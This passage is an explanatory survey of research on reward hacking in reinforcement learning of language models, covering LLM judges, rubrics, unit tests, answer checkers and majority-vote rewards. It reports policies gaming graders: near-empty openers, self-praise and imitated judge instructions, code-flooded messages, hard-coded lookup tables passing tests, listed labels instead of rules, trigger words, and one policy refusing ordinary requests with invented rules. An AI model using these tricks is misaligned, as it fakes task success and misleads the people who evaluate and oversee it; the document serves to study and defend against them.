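Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for warning about a side effect and −2 for recommending an unnecessary test. A response that only names the drug earns $(5+2)/10 = 0.7$. If the judge wrongly credits it with the warning, it earns 1.0.

The policy can't change the question, the reference or the rubric in any of these set-ups, but the judge receives them and the response as one text. A response can therefore include praise for itself or imitate the judge's instructions. Liu and colleagues put markers around each response and told the judge to treat anything crafted to win a high score as very poor, because policies in their preliminary runs had written such text.

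### Near-empty answers

A judge can accept responses with almost no content even when it has a reference answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe discovering this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence rose sharply. It had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept marking as correct.

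The researchers then tried ten such responses on five sets of questions. The ten included a blank space, single punctuation marks and the word for "solution" in other languages. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive. The table gives each judge's false-positive rate, the percentage of these responses it accepted.

| Judge | Average over all ten responses and five question sets | Highest rate for one response on one question set |
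|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier, a model trained for grading | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Master-RM-7B, the retrained judge | 0.1 | 2.9 |

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. On normal answers, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 compared with 0.90.

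Zhao and colleagues propose retraining the judge. They sampled 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded responses, had GPT-4o-mini write new solutions, and kept only the first sentence of each, labelled as wrong. They then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on all 180,000 examples to produce Master-RM-7B. The ten test responses did not appear in the added data, so the judge had learned to reject openers in general. Its agreement with human graders was 0.90, so the extra negative examples had not made it too strict. The added examples cover only the beginnings of solutions, and the researchers leave open how judges handle phrases that usually come at the end, such as a claim to have checked the work.

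A flaw in the judge matters only if the policy produces responses that exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore calculate a pattern's exposure, the average number of times that each update rewards it. They multiply the pattern's false-positive rate by the rate at which the starting policy produces it and by the number of responses per update. With 256 responses per update, a pattern that makes up 1 percent of responses and passes three quarters of the time has an exposure of 1.92, which was the lowest exposure at which any pattern took hold in their main runs.

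Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, but that pattern had the judge's highest false-positive rate in only six. The policy almost never produced these patterns naturally, so the researchers had added them to its fine-tuning data, and the runs without this step showed no exploitation within 300 updates. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the prediction method than for how often such exploits arise. Exposure also didn't predict what happened later, when another pattern sometimes replaced the first.

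### Overwhelming the judge with code

An agent can also get past a judge by writing too much. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated smartphone. Its checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending an email, with a reference sequence. Code checks the details that must match exactly, such as which email the agent answered. A judge that also sees the user's task compares the agent's free text with the reference text.

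In the benchmark's search tasks, the only action of this kind is the final message to the user, so the reward depends heavily on the judge. When the researchers used an early version of the checker as a reward, the agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code. One message was mostly nested conditions and did not give the user the answer, but the judge accepted it. The researchers then added a second judgement, the same for every task, about the message's style. In follow-up experiments, this stopped the exploit and prevented further hacking.

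Restricting the judge to free text also made the checker more accurate. Among 450 hand-labelled agent runs, 99 percent of those the checker accepted were successes, compared with 53 percent for a judge that worked alone and received all the actions and criteria at once. The runs came from agents powered by various models, so the 99 percent doesn't show how well the checker would withstand a policy trained against it.

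### Judges that reason before scoring

Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score do better on standard tests. Liu and colleagues examined whether these judges also provide a better reward. They replaced human raters with a stronger model, as Gao and colleagues did in their experiments on reward models. This gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They used its scores on about 164,000 responses to train smaller judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

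The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with up to 8 billion parameters, learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning as well as its scores. They then had a round of reinforcement learning, which mainly led to fewer badly formatted verdicts. The finished judges supplied the reward for GRPO training of three policies: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

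With non-reasoning judges, all the policies showed the usual overoptimization pattern, in which the gold score rises and then falls, and most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge used in training. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge did not prevent the fall, and neither did a KL penalty.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to mislead judges. The two scores alone would have made training look successful. In the 100 responses that the researchers inspected, the Llama policy consistently refused ordinary requests, justified the refusal with an invented rule and added text vouching for its own answer. They rewrote the gold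 judge's instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still gave such responses high scores.

The exploit also worked on a judge that was not used in training. In the Arena-Hard benchmark, a judge (here GPT-4.1) compares a model's responses with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy won about 90 percent of the comparisons in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3, and 39 percent in the benchmark's other part, a set of hard prompts. Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 91 percent on creative writing and 86 percent on hard prompts, nearly the same as o3 on both. The policies that started from Qwen models scored lower, so the effect seems to depend on the starting model.

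*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder version of the same problem. The researchers built a known flaw into the reward by adding a bonus to the judge's score whenever a response praised itself. The resulting model scored 23.7 percent on a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 percent for a model trained without the bonus, but it scored slightly higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 compared with 8.5). The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge gives higher scores for some of the same features that the flawed reward encouraged.

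### Test-set agreement and behaviour in training

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how well each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The table compares these figures with what happened to the policies' gold scores.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
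|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, given rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Similar reward hacking |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Similar reward hacking |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

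How often a judge agreed with the gold judge did not predict the gold scores of the policies trained against it. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge agreed less often than the 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge, but its policies reached much higher gold scores. The same reasoning judge agreed about as often as the one that had learned to reason without copying, and the results were again very different. One likely reason, as with the held-out accuracy of reward models, is that the test responses came from existing models, none of which had trained against these judges.

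The successful judges were the ones with access to the gold judge's reasoning. Judges that copied short reasoning, averaging about 43 tokens, led to more severe hacking than those that copied about 200 tokens, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 tokens gave the best results. Judge size also mattered, since the gold judge's scores still fell for policies trained with a reasoning judge of 1.7 billion parameters, though less than for policies trained with a non-reasoning judge of the same size.

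Liu and colleagues conclude that detailed supervision of the judge's reasoning may be critical. But a judge that copies another model's reasoning may also copy its mistakes, and an exploit that works on the small judge would then work on the gold judge too. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations. Either way, the rising gold score did not mean that the answers were good. A gold reward model built from biased ratings has the same limit.

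### Errors in applying a rubric

Rubrics give the judge narrower questions, which should leave less room for persuasion. Mahmoud and colleagues examined two ways a rubric-based reward can still fail. In what they call verifier failure, the judge (their "verifier") credits a criterion that the response doesn't meet. In the other, the judge applies the rubric correctly, but the rubric omits something important.

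The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one in each field. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel on 83 percent of medical criteria and 76 percent of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92 percent in both fields. The panel consisted of three models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and was not used in training.

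Every 25 updates, the researchers checked the criteria for which the policy had begun to receive credit. They counted a credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak judge, the rubric-weighted share of incorrect new credits rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent in medicine and between 19 and 28 percent in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed much the same rise under the weak judge in medicine, so using a more capable policy did not prevent the problem.

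Results were similar on HealthBench, an external medical benchmark. Under the weak judge, the policy's score peaked at update 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by update 450, while under the strong judge it kept essentially all of its gain.

The incorrect credits fell into three groups of similar size. In 36 percent of cases, a criterion required several things and the judge accepted a response that supplied only some of them. In 35 percent, the judge treated something the response left unstated as if it were there. In the remaining 29 percent, the judge accepted a loose match, such as a related concept or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

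The panel is far from a perfect reference. On about 3,200 criteria in each field that human experts had labelled, its members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. The strong training judge scored 80, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The panel members were therefore individually no better than the strong judge they were checking. The panel is useful because its members are separate models that had to agree, but some of the credits counted as incorrect under the strong judge may be the panel's own mistakes.

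Calling three large models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also developed a measure that needs no judge. They show the policy the rubric, sample responses, and calculate how much less probable those responses become when the rubric is removed. If the difference shrinks, the policy has learned to respond without the rubric as it would with it. In all four runs, this measure closely followed the panel's reward and reached its best value within 100 updates of that reward's peak. The weak judge's reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not show when to stop training.

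### What the rubric leaves out

The same panel compared the starting model with the final policy from the medical run that used the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4 percent when it did not. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained policy's responses were 1.07 points more complete but 0.85 points less accurate, 1.10 points less relevant and 2.91 points less concise.

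The rubrics are a plausible explanation. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2 percent of the weight rewarded responses for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain format. Only 8.6 percent went to criteria that required the judge to verify a claim or check that something was absent. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of the first kind of criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Responses became longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

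This evidence is correlational, and each configuration had only one training run. A direct test would be to retrain with different weights or with added penalties for false and irrelevant claims. The measure based on the policy's own probabilities would not reveal the problem, because its target is the responses written with the rubric. It kept improving in the strong-judge runs even though judges without the rubric preferred the starting model.

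### When a stronger judge helps

A stronger judge helps most when the weaker one misreads responses or misapplies criteria. In the rubric experiments, switching to the strong judge reduced the loss in overall quality, rated without the rubric, from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Some loss remained because a judge that follows an incomplete rubric more faithfully still rewards incomplete answers.

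*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found a similar benefit for judges that check school mathematics without a reference answer. A policy with 0.5 billion parameters initially answered 33 percent of test questions correctly. After 150 updates with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge, only 9 percent of its answers were correct, but the judge accepted almost all of them. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, accuracy was still 33 percent at the end, while acceptance rose from 47 to 58 percent. Most exploits were fluent solutions that contained a mistake. For example, the larger judge accepted an answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy that set out every step correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

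The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained about 5 percentage points in mathematics when Wang rewarded it for correct answers, but made no detectable gain with any of the judges, including those that prevented damage. Across model families, a judge's size alone was also a poor guide to how often it accepted wrong answers. Late in training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 47 percent of the smaller policy's wrong answers, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted 76 percent and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge accepted 89 percent.

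A larger judge can be worse at rejecting near-empty answers. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 12.6 percent of these answers on average, while the 72-billion-parameter version accepted 66.8 percent. Asking the judge to reason and taking a majority vote over five attempts reduced the larger model's rate to 50.9 percent but raised the smaller one's to 40.4 percent. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better in mathematics, where it cut the larger model's rate on one benchmark from 78.7 to 2.8 percent. A large judge that sees the question may solve it and compare its own solution with the reference, but this experiment doesn't test that explanation. Removing the question helped less on general reasoning questions, where the judge often needs the question to decide whether an answer is right.

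Training a judge to be more accurate can also make it easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared a small reasoning model with a version that other researchers had fine-tuned for grading. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9 percent versus 93.3 percent), but it accepted a lone opening brace as the answer to 63 percent of problems, compared with 13 percent for the original. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one of three.

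The reasoning judges of Liu and colleagues are the clearest case of one weakness replacing another. They removed the decline that non-reasoning judges had caused, but running the judge took as many machines as training the policy, and the policies found an exploit that also worked on much larger models. A developer who replaces a judge therefore has to test the new one on responses from a policy trained against it, and have people read some of those responses.

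## Programmatic verifiers: answer checkers, unit tests and what they leave unchecked

A programmatic verifier applies fixed rules, so it isn't affected by the self-praise and confident tone that can mislead a judge. But it can accept a response that doesn't solve the task or reject a correct one.

### From response to reward

For a mathematics problem, the verifier usually extracts the final answer from the response, normalizes it (for example by deleting spaces), compares it with a reference answer and returns 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it extracts the code and runs it on test inputs. An error at any of these steps can make the verifier accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

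| Step | How a wrong response gets accepted | How a right response gets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The reference is 12, the response says "12 looks tempting, but the answer is 15", and the verifier takes the first number | The response gives 12 without the marker that the verifier looks for |
| Normalization | The verifier deletes brackets and commas, so the pair (1,2) becomes 12 | The response gives 1/2, the reference is 0.5, and the verifier doesn't convert fractions |
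| Comparison | The verifier allows an error of one part in 10,000, so 10,001 matches 10,000 | The response gives an equivalent formula that the verifier can't match to the reference |
| Execution | The code prints the expected output, and the verifier doesn't check what the function returns | The code is correct but gives the function a different name |
| Verdict | The code ends the process early, and the verifier reports success unless it has seen a test fail | The code is correct but slow, and the verifier counts a timeout as a failure |

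Answer checkers mostly fail by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. When a rule-based checker accepts a mathematics answer, the answer is correct at least 99 percent of the time. But rule-based checkers accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct mathematics answers on average, and 35 to 58 percent of correct answers to general science questions.

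In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured such rejections without human graders by rewriting reference answers in ways that kept their mathematical meaning, so any rejection was an error. On identical inputs, four widely used verifiers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewritten answers. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on about half of them. For one default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures on answer forms it was supposed to handle. Part of a policy's improvement under such a verifier may therefore come from learning the format it accepts. The audit also found an accepted error like the one in the table. According to Gupta and Joshi, one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger.

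### Three tests and a lookup table

Test suites more often fail by accepting wrong programs. Suppose a task asks for a function that adds up the digits of a number. The prompt shows the three tests that the verifier will run: 15 should give 6, 204 should give 6, and 9 should give 9. This response passes all three:

```python
def digit_sum(n):
    return {15: 6, 204: 6, 9: 9}[n]
```

The function looks up the expected outputs and crashes on any other number. A hidden fourth test, such as one that expects 18 for the input 99, would catch it. If the prompt included that test too, the policy could add an entry for it.

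The hidden test would also catch a less obvious error. A program that keeps adding digits until only one is left passes the three visible tests, because all three sums are below 10, but it returns 9 for 99. The error looks like an honest misreading of the task, and the program earns the same reward as the lookup table.

Gaps like this are common in the test suites that developers use. Gupta and Joshi report that measured pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, fell by up to 28.9 percent when the number of tests was increased 80-fold. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source projects, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests for 28.5 percent of the sampled tasks. That figure counts tasks where a wrong fix can pass, so it doesn't measure how often a policy would produce one. Agents that can edit the test files have other ways to pass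 without a correct fix, depending on what they can access during the rollout.

A proof checker such as Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

The lookup table has a counterpart in logical reasoning. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models facts about trains and asked for a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. In a small example, train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The answer "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" also labels each train correctly, so a verifier that checks only the labels accepts it.

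Helff and colleagues detect such answers by checking the same response again on a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name but the same colour and other properties. The rule about red cars still works on the copy, but the list fails because there is no train0. They count a response as a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the renamed one. The method requires only the model's output, so it works on models whose weights and reasoning are not public. It also catches disguised lists, such as a "rule" that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or car10_1.

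The benchmark had 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Genuine solutions also rose, from about 550 to about 800, so most of the gain from extra reasoning was real. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. One small model, gpt-5-nano, produced nearly three quarters of the total.

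None of the models classified as trained without RLVR produced a shortcut. This comparison is suggestive, but the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had longer reinforcement learning than its predecessor, produced 13 shortcuts.

A controlled experiment provides stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model in the same way, except that one was rewarded by the ordinary verifier and the other by the verifier with renamed objects. With the ordinary verifier, the training reward and the score on renamed tasks separated at about update 250. The reward kept climbing while the score levelled off, and after 500 updates the gap was about 3.5 points, out of a maximum reward of 10. With the renamed verifier, the gap stayed near zero. The ordinary verifier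 therefore caused the shortcuts in this setting. However, all of the tasks were train puzzles, so it is unclear how often this happens in mathematics or other kinds of reasoning.

### Testing a verifier before training

Before training starts, developers can check whether a verifier accepts wrong answers. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many unusual inputs. Ray's system generates deliberately awkward responses, labels each as right or wrong, and runs them through a loose verifier and a strict one. Responses that only the loose verifier accepts point to specific bugs.

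Ray wrote common bugs into the loose verifiers. Over ten runs, these verifiers accepted 83 percent of wrong mathematics answers, 87 percent of wrong tool calls and 56 percent of wrong programs, while the strict versions accepted none. The percentages depend on which bugs and responses Ray chose, so they don't estimate error rates in practice. The results of fixing the bugs one at a time are more useful.

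| Verifier | Checks so far | Wrong responses accepted (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Takes the first number in the response | 83.3 |
| | Also requires a marked final answer | 23.3 |
| | Also rejects contradictory final answers | 23.3 |
| | Also requires a close numerical match | 0 |
| Code | Accepts printed output and runs only visible tests | 55 |
| | Requires the function to return the right value | 26 |
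| | Also runs hidden tests | 0 |

Ray also ran 100 of the mathematics responses through two existing open-source verifiers. The library math-verify accepted all 40 correct answers and 10 of the 60 wrong ones. In those ten, the right value appeared in the text, but the response never gave it as a final answer. A stricter verifier built on the algebra package SymPy also accepted all 40 correct answers and none of the wrong ones. It failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with 10 for math-verify, so it could reject correct answers on a more varied set.

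A low acceptance rate can be misleading. The jsonschema validator accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them.

Simple search methods found the planted bugs quickly. In 94 of 100 trials, they found a wrong response that the loose mathematics verifier accepted within two queries, searching a fixed pool of response templates. One search method reached an average reward of 0.97 while only 15 percent of its answers were correct. Ray didn't train a language model, so these results show that the bugs are easy to find in a small pool, but a real policy might produce such responses much less often.

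Checking a trained policy's responses fills part of that gap. In the 2026 study *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a separate verifier for each theorem. One of the researchers then independently judged 177 of the models' answers, 101 that the verifiers had accepted and 76 that they had rejected. The researcher traced no mistake to a faulty verifier and found no sign of reward hacking. Verifiers written by a model can therefore be reliable, at least in a narrow domain where an expert can check the results.

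### Random noise and systematic error

An error rate alone doesn't determine what happens in training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed a verifier that makes random errors. It accepts each correct response with a fixed probability, the true-positive rate (TPR), and each wrong response with another, the false-positive rate (FPR). The average reward for a correct response then exceeds that for a wrong one by

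$$J = \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}.$$

A verifier that accepts 80 percent of correct responses and 30 percent of wrong ones has $J = 0.5$. GRPO compares rollouts of the same prompt, so a bonus that right and wrong responses share has no effect on which of them it favours. If $p$ is the probability that the policy answers wrongly, it changes in their idealized model of GRPO at the rate

$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

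where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except $J$ is positive between the extremes, so wrong answers die out if $J$ is above zero and take over if it is below. Noise that leaves $J$ positive slows training without changing where it ends. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems showed the same change of direction at $J = 0$.

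Real training runs stop after a limited number of updates, so slower learning can still produce a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that the Python models scored 20.8 without noise. At $J = 0.3$, the score fell to 16.0 when the verifier mostly erred by rejecting correct programs and to 14.6 when it mostly erred by accepting wrong ones.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested how much noise an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model could tolerate on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result for all of a prompt's rollouts at once. This reverses the sign of every advantage $A$. If it happens with probability $q$, the average advantage is

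$$(1-q)A + q(-A) = (1-2q)A,$$

so 20 percent noise leaves 60 percent of the learning signal. Up to that level, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of training without noise, and at 30 percent it was 2 points lower. The estimates are rough. At 20 percent noise, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

Noise did more harm when it affected individual rollouts than when it affected whole groups. With 10 percent noise, the best score was 0.864 for individual rollouts and 0.891 for whole groups, compared with 0.900 without noise. Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a prompt came up, so, as they note, it doesn't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots.

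In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such blind spots by adding systematic errors to a correct arithmetic checker. A systematic error depends on some property of the response, so the policy can learn to trigger or avoid it. In one experiment, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". The policy learned to open with that word, kept reasoning mostly correctly, and stopped improving at a lower accuracy than with a correct checker. When the trigger was "python", the policy learned to write Python-like code followed by a made-up output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracies as 85.6 percent with a correct checker, 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python".

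Loose numerical tolerance also stopped progress. By about update 50, the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer because the policy had learned to give approximate answers. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range so that only answers on one side of the correct value passed. This lowered the initial error rate but worsened the final results, probably because training now pushed answers in one direction.

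Rejecting correct answers did less damage. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the task. The Olmo model learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Rejections that the policy can't avoid are worse, because the policy can't learn from a domain where the verifier rejects every answer.

These results are compatible with Rad and colleagues' analysis, but they limit its use for prediction. With systematic errors, $J$ changes as the policy changes. Once every response contains the trigger, the verifier accepts all wrong answers, so $J$ cannot be above zero. A high $J$ at the start of training is a poor predictor of whether this will happen.

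### Training on leaky tests

The blind spots in ordinary test suites are also systematic, because a weak test accepts the same wrong program every time. Zhang (2026) examined their effect in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixing the main analyses in advance. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 MBPP tasks for 400 updates. Five runs used the original tests, about three per task, and five used an extended set of about 105 per task. The two groups were otherwise the same.

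The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more training reward than the extended tests. On 292 new tasks scored with the extended tests, the group trained on the extended tests did better by only 0.20 points. The upper confidence bound on that difference was 0.75 points, half the margin that Zhang had set in advance for a meaningful loss. Both groups improved on the starting model. The original tests had therefore inflated the reward without measurably harming the policy.

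Zhang had also predicted where the accepted errors would occur. Before training, the untrained model wrote 16 solutions to each task, and Zhang recorded how many of those that passed the original tests failed the extended ones. The results of this audit correlated strongly with the share of accepted errors during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). On tasks the audit flagged as leaky, 45.9 percent of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the others.

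Some programs failed an extended test without being wrong. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 failures and judged 48 percent to be real bugs (confidence interval 36 to 61 percent). In the others, the extended test was faulty, used an invalid input, followed a different convention or hit a resource limit.

The share of accepted errors stayed at about 15 percent throughout training, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. Runs twice as long with two other small models also showed no growth, although the data for one of them were too limited to rule out growth. The result plausibly differs from the train puzzles because each weak test accepts a different mistake, while listing labels works on every puzzle. How the update favours some accepted errors over others also matters. The result covers models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks, and a stronger policy might find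 a more general exploit.

### Measuring the true reward exactly

Even the extended tests were an imperfect reference. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program can compute the true reward exactly. Access rules allow or block an action based on ten features, such as the user's role and the type of tool, and the model must explain a decision by citing the features responsible for it. The features can take only 124,416 combinations of values, so a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine a decision. The true reward is high when an explanation cites all the features in such a set and few irrelevant ones.

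The researchers then made flawed versions of this verifier. Before training, they measured each version's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half an error. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 updates. The model's true reward started at 0.731. Where the table gives two results, they come from separate runs.

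| What the verifier rewards | Selection error before training | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| The exact true reward | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Citing enough features to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Citing the relevant features, with no penalty for extra ones | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Stating the right decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| The true reward, but misreading each feature's citation 15 percent of the time | 0.143 | 0.678 and 0.648 |
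| The true reward, but treating some related features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |

The clearest hacking occurred when the verifier checked only that a response cited enough features to determine the decision. The policy learned to cite extra ones, in one case eight when three were enough. In the first of these runs, the proxy reward reached 0.940 on new examples while the true reward fell to 0.667. When the verifier checked only the decision, almost every response stated the right one, so all of a prompt's rollouts received the same reward, and 137 of 150 updates had no learning signal.

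Selection error was therefore not enough to predict the damage. It was highest for the verifier that checked only the decision, but the verifier that ignored padding did more harm. Arunkumar and colleagues also considered whether a verifier scores explanations too high or too low on average, and how many updates have any differences in reward to learn from. When the same amount of misranking reached the updates, verifiers that scored too high did about 2.3 times as much damage.

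In ten further runs, with a second implementation and two models, rewarding sufficient citations always led to a lower true reward than exact verification. But the loss was smaller, between 0.017 and 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

### When the answer key is a vote

Some methods don't use a reference answer. The policy answers each question several times, its most common answer is treated as correct, and every rollout that gives that answer earns a reward. This can work well at first. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which only 37 percent of the voted answers were correct but 92 percent of the rewards were correct, because when the voted answer was wrong, most other wrong answers differed from it and so rightly earned nothing.

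The policy can also raise this reward by giving the same final answer across its rollouts, even if that answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that ended up answering 0 to science questions regardless of their content. Its reasoning still contained the correct results, but all of its rollouts gave 0 as the final answer, so each earned the full reward.

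*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) explains why larger training sets can make this worse. A habit that moves all answers in the same direction, such as a preference for 0, is rewarded on every problem, while a change that helps with one problem is rewarded only on that problem. The paper cites a finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) similarly links the question of when votes can replace verification to whether the votes' errors share a component across a batch.

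*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proposes stopping the update from acting directly on the answer tokens, so that the policy can't raise its reward just by making a common answer more likely. Outside checks also help. Gupta and Joshi report that verifying the majority answer with Lean gave almost the same average score as using true answers (35.40 compared with 35.56). Providing correct labels for a fifth of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose at random.

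### What hardening each step costs

Stricter extraction adds almost no computing time, but the verifier rejects correct answers until the policy learns the required format. In experiments by Egashira and colleagues, penalizing a common format delayed learning but barely changed the final result.

Improving normalization and comparison often involves asking a model to review answers that the rules reject. Gupta and Joshi describe two such systems. One added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each update take 6 percent longer, while the other added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7 percent. The study of the first system didn't report how often the reviewing model accepted wrong answers. Another checker was far more accurate than math-verify at classifying answers, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

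For code, most of the effort goes into writing good tests. Zhang found that repairing the 18 worst suites out of 250 would remove about half of the accepted errors, so an audit that identifies the worst suites can save much of the work. Automatically written tests also need checking. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9 percent of the tests that a language model wrote to repair weak suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. A procedure that ran proposed repairs in an isolated environment fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

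Renaming objects takes little extra compute, but it works only if the names don't affect the answer. It also can't detect a wrong rule that fits all the examples, because that rule fits the renamed copy too.

If an accurate verifier takes too many resources to run on every update, developers can alternate it with a less demanding one. Egashira and colleagues found that using a correct verifier for one update in ten was enough to overcome most of the plateaus. Preventing the collapse caused by the "python" trigger required a correct verifier on every second update, and in most cases the policy kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

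## The rollout: what the policy can reach, and how sampling settings shape what is rewarded

A model that answers a mathematics question in a single response can affect its score only through the text it submits. During a rollout, a coding agent can also read files, run commands and sometimes use the internet. If it can access the tests, the answer or the timer used to score it, it can raise its reward without doing better work.

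### How an agent's rollout runs

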